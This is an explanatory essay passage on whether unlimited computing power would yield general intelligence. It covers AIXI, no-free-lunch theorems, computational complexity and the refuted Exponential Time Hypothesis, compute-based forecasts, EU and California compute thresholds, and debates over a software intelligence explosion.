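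Amodei still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thought a few inventions, such as gene editing, drive most of the field's progress, and scientists could have made many of them years earlier. He also expected AI to find ways around every limit on his list except physical law, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what once required live animals. The estimate isn't absurd, but it depends on how much of the waiting AI can avoid, which doesn't depend on thinking speed alone.

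### Which gaps are only delays?

Waiting for biological processes to run their course looks like the most lasting of these limits. Better-chosen experiments will shorten the wait, but some questions about ageing or the long-term effects of a drug will take years to answer however much computing power scientists have.

The memory gap is more likely to be temporary. Human brains keep learning without losing most of what they know, training on a year of experience takes little compute, and methods that reduce forgetting already work in small models. Agents' poor results in writing code for large systems also look temporary. Their success at longer research tasks nearly tripled in seven months, though researchers also changed what they gave the agents, which may account for part of the increase.

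It is less clear what limits research judgement. The gap in forecasting almost disappeared within a year, although extrapolating from the mid-2025 scores would have predicted a lasting one. But forecasters find out whether they were right, while the TASTE labels record only what a few researchers thought after ten minutes. Someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair to learn which was better. In machine learning, where many experiments take hours and mostly need chips, more compute could supply those answers quickly. In medicine, an AI would have to wait as long as anyone else to find out whether its judgement was good.

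## Would unlimited computing power give every kind of intelligence?

Computing power might be the only limit on an AI system's abilities, apart from the time spent waiting for experiments. The arguments on both sides rely on mathematics and thought experiments.

### Any computer can run any program

An ordinary computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure if it has the right program and enough time and memory, as can the Turing machines to which Hassabis compared brains. This property is called universality. According to the argument from universality, brains obey the laws of physics and a computer can simulate anything those laws allow, so a computer with enough time and memory could do whatever a brain does, including think.

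The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes this argument in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*. He says he proved in the 1980s, using quantum theory, that a computer can simulate any physical object in as much detail as we like. Elsewhere he argues that people can in principle understand anything that anyone could explain. If so, any two minds with this ability can differ only in speed, memory and what they know.

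Yet Deutsch thinks AI is held back by the lack of a theory of how minds create new explanations, not by hardware. He thinks philosophers will have to help find that theory. He compared building AI without it to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we make them tall enough.

These views are consistent, because universality guarantees that a suitable program exists but not that anyone will find it. McCarthy made much the same point to Moravec in 1976. Unlimited computing power is enough only for someone who has the program or could recognise it among all the others.

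However, Deutsch's pessimism about existing methods looks mistaken today. He wrote that the field had made no progress in sixty years, but neural networks now solve open problems in mathematics, and their developers did not need a philosophical theory of explanation to build them. Deutsch could reply that solving a problem someone else has posed is different from creating a new explanation.

Differences in speed and memory can also matter a great deal. Someone who thought at a millionth of the normal speed would need about 2,700 years to do one day's thinking. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen imagines an ant with billions of years to live and galaxies full of notebooks. It might eventually work out how human civilisation functions, but no such ant will ever exist, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks.

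### Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's agent

With unlimited computing power, a developer might not need to find the right program, because a computer could try every program. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff showed how to use this idea for prediction. His method gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The method discards any program whose output contradicts the data so far, then predicts the next bit by a weighted vote among the rest.

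Suppose the data so far are 010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, while a 15-bit program prints 010101 and then only ones. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so if these were the only two programs that fit the data, the method would give a 97% chance (32/33) that the next bit is 0.

If a program of K bits is producing the data, this method is guaranteed to make at most K wrong predictions, however long the data continue. The programs' weights add up to no more than 1 at the start, and every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated, so the total can't fall below that program's weight of 2^(−K), which it would reach after K halvings. A similar result holds for data that are partly random.

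Around 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards from its surroundings. It treats every program that fits its experience so far as a possible description of the world, and gives each plan the value

value = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q)

where ℓ(q) is the length of program q, R(q) is the total reward the plan would earn if q were true, and the sum covers all the programs that fit. AIXI takes the first step of the best plan, observes the result and calculates again. It is optimal in the sense that no other agent would earn more on average across all these possible worlds, weighted in this way.

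AIXI is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that unlimited computing power would be enough. One short definition covers chess, conversation and scientific research, with no separate design for each. But no computer can run it, even with unlimited time and memory. Applying the weights exactly requires knowing whether a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps will ever print anything. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always answer such questions. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

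Developers could approximate AIXI by limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers. But there are about 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, roughly the length of a 40-character line of text, and AIXI would have to consider them all for every decision.

The weights also depend on the programming language. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for any data by at most a fixed number of bits. For prediction, enough data will outweigh this difference, but an agent may never collect that data. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a badly chosen language, AIXI can start out almost certain that departing from one routine would end all its future rewards. It would then keep to the routine and so never discover its mistake.

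AIXI also needs experience. Without information about today's weather, it can't work out whether it is raining. And its guarantees don't apply to the methods developers use. Kim and colleagues' models, for example, improved toward a limit as they grew, but other methods could beat that limit with the same text.

### A dog that thinks very fast

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Most people would say no. The dog would have the same kinds of thoughts, only faster, so more computing power would not produce a new kind of intelligence.

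In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps as people are smarter than dogs. Bostrom thought either kind could eventually build the other. A fast human mind could spend centuries of its own time designing a better mind, which a fast dog could not do.

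Deutsch would agree that the dog can't become a scientist by thinking faster, but he denies that a similar gap could exist between people and a better mind. He thinks a person with enough time and paper could follow any explanation. Vinge's example can't settle this disagreement, because a dog's mind is below the level at which Deutsch thinks only speed, memory and knowledge matter.

The example also assumes that all the added computing power goes into speed, while the dog's brain stays the same size and its experience hardly changes. A dog thinking a million times faster in an ordinary garden would experience each second as nearly 12 days, with very little to learn from. Computing power could instead go into a larger brain and more learning. A dog's cortex has about half a billion neurons, roughly a thirtieth of the human number. Cantlon and Piantadosi's ABAB example shows how a little more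 memory could let an animal learn a kind of rule it could not learn before.

Something similar happens with language models. Extra inference compute hardly helped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash use apps, which a stronger model did well on its first attempt. But larger networks with more training have gained abilities that smaller ones lacked. The dog is therefore a good argument against relying on speed alone, but a weak one against using computing power to build larger networks and train them more. It is uncertain whether a dog with a much larger brain and a good education could do algebra, and elephants give some reason to doubt it, since their brains are larger than ours.

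### No free lunch

LeCun and his co-authors based part of their case against general intelligence on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. To see how the theorems work, suppose three switches control a lamp. The switches have eight possible settings, and we have seen what the lamp does in seven of them. Two rules still fit what we have seen, one that turns the lamp on in the eighth setting and one that leaves it off. If every possible rule was equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely. Any method of predicting the lamp in the eighth setting therefore has a one in two chance of being right, however much it computes.

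The answer to LeCun was that real problems have patterns that most possible problems lack. The laws that describe the motion of the planets, for example, fit on a page. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so writing out a rule in full, with one bit for each setting, takes about a million bits. As Finzi and colleagues explain, there are too few short programs for most long strings of bits to have one. Fewer than one rule in a thousand has a program even 10 bits shorter than the full list, so almost all possible rules have no useful pattern.

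Even with unlimited computing power, a learner needs an assumption about which patterns are likely. Solomonoff's method does better than guessing because it favours short programs, and this works only if the world is fairly simple. More computing power can help a learner work out what an assumption implies, but to choose between two rules that fit all the data equally well, the learner needs a further assumption or another observation.

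### Can computation create information?

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, seems to set another limit. If everything we know about W comes from data X, then processing X can't increase our information about W:

I(W; f(X)) ≤ I(W; X)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and f is any processing that uses only X. If a blurred photograph makes a 3 and an 8 on a number plate look identical, no software can recover the right digit from that photograph alone.

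In 2019, Eric Holloway, who has a doctorate in computer engineering, applied the theorem to AI in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* He argued that AI, as a form of processing, can't add to the information in its data, and that unlimited self-improvement is impossible. He also expected progress to fade, perhaps soon, as chips stopped getting better, but AI has improved enormously since then.

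The theorem doesn't account for how hard it can be to use information that someone already has. The number 8,051 determines its two prime factors, so in the theorem's sense anyone who has the number also has the factors. But most people would have to do some work to find that they are 83 and 97. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are best, but nobody can find those moves just by reading the rules. AlphaZero, which was given the rules, had to play millions of games against itself to learn to play well.

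Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that allows for limited computing power. They look for the program P that gives the shortest total description of the data X while staying within a time limit T:

total length = |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term, called "epiplexity", is the length of the program in bits. It measures the structure that a learner with this much time can find. The second term is the average number of extra bits needed to specify the data given the program. It measures the part that still looks random.

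An encryption program might turn a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every key until one reproduced the output, and would learn that the million bits contain only 256 bits of information. If the encryption is secure, nearly all of the million bits look like noise to an observer with a realistic time limit. More computing power can therefore reveal a pattern in data that seemed to have none.

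A limited observer may also need ideas that an unlimited one could do without. In Conway's Game of Life, a few fixed rules turn squares on a grid on or off. Some patterns travel across the grid and collide in predictable ways. An unlimited observer could calculate every square, but a limited one does better by learning to recognise the patterns.

So the theorem allows a system to learn a great deal by thinking about the data it already has, but not to learn facts that those data don't depend on, such as a stranger's birthday.

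### Where measurement runs out

Weather forecasters also can't measure the air perfectly, and no computation can supply the facts they're missing. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated a computer simulation of the weather, starting it from a printed value of 0.506 instead of the full 0.506127. The two simulations soon produced completely different weather. In a chaotic system, small errors keep growing until they ruin the forecast.

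Faster computers have made three-day forecasts much better, and unlimited computing power would remove all calculation errors, but measurement errors would remain. If those errors doubled every two days, instruments ten times as accurate would extend a forecast by less than a week. Lorenz later argued that errors in the smallest air movements grow fastest, so even very good instruments would extend forecasts only a little. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

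Average weather is easier to predict: no computer can tell whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next summer, but old records give a good estimate of how many wet days to expect. People can also avoid the need for a prediction, for example by putting a roof over a stadium so that rain doesn't matter. Branwen cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones, though controlling the weather has proved harder than he hoped.

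### Why faster computers barely help with some problems

Some problems come with all the information needed to solve them but take an enormous amount of computation. One example is the 3-SAT puzzle, which has n switches and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies a position for up to three switches, and at least one of those switches must be in its specified position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that meets every condition, if there is one. Many problems in scheduling, planning and circuit design can be turned into 3-SAT puzzles.

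Trying every setting of n switches takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Each extra switch doubles the work, so a computer that could handle 40 switches would handle only 60 if it became a million times faster. The best methods known before 2026 needed roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, so a million times the speed would add about 50 switches. With unlimited computing power this wouldn't matter, but real computers have limits. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, enough to try every setting of only about 400 switches.

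Ramez Naam, whose estimates of agents' task lengths came up earlier, has used this kind of cost to argue against a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. Branwen reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

- Most tasks that need intelligence belong to classes of problem whose cost rises very steeply.
- Anyone can solve such problems only when they are small, so even the best AI could solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
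- Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

Branwen rejects every step. The steep costs apply to finding exact answers in the worst cases, and people rarely need those. The cost of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, also seems to rise exponentially. Yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05% of the shortest. One planning program turned a problem into a 3-SAT-like puzzle with nearly 20 million variables and solved it in under 15 seconds.

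A small advantage can also have large effects. Branwen calculates that the chess program Komodo would have had an expected score of about 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his best, or about 99.8% over a five-game match. He also imagines a worm with 302 neurons arguing that extra neurons would be useless because mazes are exponentially difficult.

His reply works well against the idea that complexity will keep AI close to human level, but it doesn't show that every hard problem has a convenient way round it. A decryption key that is 99% right may be useless. For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to find. If every condition in a 3-SAT puzzle names three different switches, random settings meet seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on this, even for puzzles with a perfect solution,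 is as hard as solving 3-SAT itself.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which any method for solving 3-SAT must take at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c above zero. Many researchers believed it, and hundreds of papers relied on it to argue that other problems were hard too. No one had proved it, however, and The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) notes that Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, had long doubted it publicly.

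On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that one of its AI models had found. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, gives the new running time for 3-SAT, when the number of conditions is roughly proportional to the number of switches, as

2^(kn/√(log n))

where k is a constant. The cost per switch in the exponent is k/√(log n). As n grows, this eventually falls below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. But it falls extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2, √(log n) is 4 for 65,536 switches, and it doesn't reach 8 until there are about 18 billion billion.

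The new method is so far useless in practice. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, it would beat trying every setting only in puzzles with at least 10 million switches, and older methods already struggle at around 100. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) compares it with the best earlier method, which is harder to beat. In the paper's simplified model, no algorithm of this type beats that method on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, a number with more than 1,800 digits.

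The refutation still matters for arguments about the limits of intelligence. For 27 years, researchers had treated the failure to find a better method as evidence that none existed. In fact, the limit came from the algorithms they knew, and more hardware running those algorithms would not have removed it. Strassle also shows that the saving extends beyond 3-SAT. If a computer can check a proposed answer to a problem in t steps, an algorithm can find an answer in slightly less than exponential time in t.

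Weaker limits may still hold. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose relying instead on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out running times whose exponent is a smaller power of n, such as 2^(n^0.99), and the new algorithms aren't that fast. Hard problems also don't all benefit in the same way. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems in which the chosen points of a network must all be connected. Writing such a problem as a 3-SAT puzzle in the natural way adds so many switches that it cancels the saving.

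AI has also shown that one suspected limit is real. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in November 2026 an internal Claude model proved a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, the full formula has more than six billion terms. The proof shows that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the table's size. Unlike the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this limit applies to every such method, including those nobody has thought of.

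The best-known question about the limits of computation, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The question was still open in early December 2026, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are too slow to settle it. If the answer is yes and somebody finds a fast enough method, computers could find proofs of any reasonable length almost as readily as they check them. If the answer is no, as most experts expect, some problems will stay out of reach at large sizes. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that this limit would plausibly apply to human brains too, and that a machine could still be far better than people at finding imperfect solutions.

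## Have forecasts and rules based on computing power held up?

Nobody can test what unlimited computing power would achieve. But several people have predicted what growing computing power would bring by particular dates, and enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts.

### Cheap hardware to match a brain

In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power and memory in the 2020s. He was accurate about processing power. He estimated the brain's at 100 trillion instructions a second, and Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, does about 105 trillion floating-point operations a second. But he was too optimistic about memory. He estimated the brain's at 100 million megabytes, about 3,000 times the card's 32 gigabytes.

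This success mostly shows that Moravec was good at forecasting the price of chips. To support the processing-power claim, a machine as fast as a brain would also have to do what a brain does. By Moravec's figure, a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10²³ operations in its life. Training GPT-3 took three times as many, and the largest later models have used thousands of times as many. If processing power were the main difference between people and machines, then in 2020 GPT-3 should have been about as capable as a person. Either the brain does far more computation than Moravec thought, or it learns more from each operation than GPT-3 did.

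### Human-level AI between 2026 and 2032

Cannell's 2022 forecast is a more direct test because it was about abilities. He estimated that a human brain uses about 10²⁵ operations to learn, extended the trend in training compute, and concluded that AI would be roughly as capable as people between 2026 and 2032. Training compute reached that level early, with outside estimates putting GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

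It's too soon to judge the rest of the forecast. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and persuades people better than champion debaters do, but it can't reliably load a dishwasher or learn a job by doing it. Cannell expected robots to lag behind, since they also need efficient chips and affordable bodies. But his forecast is hard to prove wrong because he didn't say which abilities a system would need. He also expected AI to match ravens between 2016 and 2024, and people could still disagree about whether it did.

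Even a completely accurate forecast based on compute would not show that compute caused the progress, because algorithms were improving too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have made training three times as efficient each year. It adds Anthropic's informal estimate that improvements after pretraining, such as better prompts and tools, are worth another factor of three. Over four years, compute would grow about 400-fold and methods would improve about 6,600-fold, so compute would account for 41% of the combined gain, measured in powers of ten. These rates are very uncertain. For 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval for annual growth in compute runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Still, a forecaster could have reached the same dates as Cannell by extending a graph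 of algorithmic efficiency.

Cases where compute and methods did not improve together are more informative. Cannell's formula would rank GPT-4.5 above the Claude models that later beat it with a fraction of its training compute. He accepted that AI might need new algorithms, but thought ideas were easy to come by and the hardware to test them was scarce. He could therefore argue that Anthropic's better methods were a product of compute, because the company needed so much of it for experiments.

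### The slowdown that didn't come

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2022 that growth in training compute would soon slow and might already be slowing. Training was expensive, AI chips were in short supply, and splitting one model across many chips caused delays in moving data between them. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous network from 2012, a more than fivefold increase each year. CSET thought it almost certain that developers could not sustain that rate.

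They kept it up, or nearly did, for several more years. If the outside estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, its training took about 13,000 times as much compute as GPT-3's less than five years earlier, roughly a sevenfold increase each year. If the estimate is ten times too high, the increase was still about 4.5-fold a year.

The largest training runs may have stopped growing since then, as Anthropic has reached the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This looks a little like CSET's prediction, but a shortage of chips doesn't seem to be the cause. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the world's AI computing capacity is still growing about 3.3-fold a year. CSET was right that better algorithms would become more important, but less accurate in predicting that researchers would turn from brute force to systems for specific applications, since general models increasingly do that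 work.

If CSET had been right about compute, the years after 2022 would have tested how far researchers could get by improving their methods while compute stayed roughly constant.

### Legal thresholds

Some lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. It's a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

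The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

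California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report on each new model above the threshold. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. President Biden had used the same threshold in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

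A fixed threshold makes sense only if a given amount of compute keeps producing about the same level of ability, but methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁵ in about two years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so this tenfold drop could take anywhere from one year to nearly six.

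Capable models have appeared below both thresholds. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. Its base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below California's threshold if Anthropic's figures include all the training that the law counts. In that case, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a report on them, although it would have required OpenAI to publish one on the less capable GPT-4.5 if the law had been in force.

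Both thresholds also exclude inference compute, so a developer can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer without raising the total counted under the law.

A single computing threshold is also a poor measure of risks that depend on different abilities. A model could help someone design a dangerous virus without being able to write a program or hold a conversation. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

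Thresholds can still work as a first filter, since nobody has built a frontier language model with a ten-thousandth of today's compute. The EU's threshold should fail less badly, because the Commission can designate a model below it based on benchmark results or number of users, and a developer above it can argue that its model isn't dangerous. California's technology department must review the state's definition every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change it.

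### Could a shortage of experiments stop AI from improving itself?

Moravec argued in 1976 that faster computers would help researchers by letting them test more ideas. A similar argument now concerns AI systems that do AI research. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI finds better methods, those methods produce more capable AI, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Sceptics answer that new methods must be tested, which takes compute.

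Whether they are right depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and compute. The table shows what happens when AI adds a great deal of research labour at a company with a fixed amount of compute. It uses the formula for two equally weighted inputs and sets the company's initial speed of progress to 1.

| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
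|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, about 0 and 2.58, are at opposite ends of the table. They calculated that if σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to become so much easier to find as methods improve that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. They found this condition fairly implausible.

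Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate for experiments close in size to the largest models is weakened most by their assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of such experiments each company could run, so the data contain no example of a company that could run more. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

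Epoch AI's researchers had earlier argued for a limit based on American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery is about 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replied that a value of 0.7 would mean even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold, which he found implausibly low. He argued that they could stop bad experiments early, learn more from small ones and make every part of the software more efficient, while factories offer few similar opportunities. Factory studies also measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

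Davidson also argued that a fixed supply of chips doesn't limit a company to a fixed number of experiments, because a new method that halves the compute needed for training lets it run twice as many. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that these need more compute as the models grow. But training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for years, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen, and progress in algorithms has not slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the leading companies were also doubling or tripling their staff each year. If companies can now stay at the frontier without larger training runs, as Kaplan suggested, their growing supply of chips will allow more full-sized experiments each year, and the sceptic's objection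 will be much weaker.

Davidson concluded that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would allow a long acceleration before compute became a serious limit. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years' progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years' progress at about 20%.

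AI labour also needs compute. This complicates the argument, because a chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the feedback is today without choosing a value for σ. Research effort and the efficiency of methods have both been growing about threefold a year. This suggests that effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress will slow, because new ideas get harder to find. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, so for AI to sustain the acceleration without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

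The paper estimates the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers thought Claude had made them four times as productive. By this estimate, the feedback would have to be about 1.7 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Naam's own analysis put this at 5 to 10 times.

A lower estimate of how much AI helps researchers would explain much of this difference. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high and cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those numbers, the same calculation gives a gain of only 2% to 4% per point, so the feedback would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong.

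But the gain per point is probably rising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used its best internal model in October thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

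In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) is much more confident that AI will soon take over the research. He argues that improving AI is like the kind of mathematics AI is already best at, because both reward persistence and combining known ideas. He adds that developers care only whether a new method works, not whether it leads to a deeper theory. But a proof checker needs very little compute to confirm a proof, while testing a new training method means training a model with it. If the most valuable methods show their advantage only in large models, as transformers did, testing them will require large training runs.

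*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a possible way around this. Researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small models.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of these obstacles from the public report. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are too weak to settle the question. An AI company could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams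 extra staff, extra compute or both, and comparing how much faster each group made progress.
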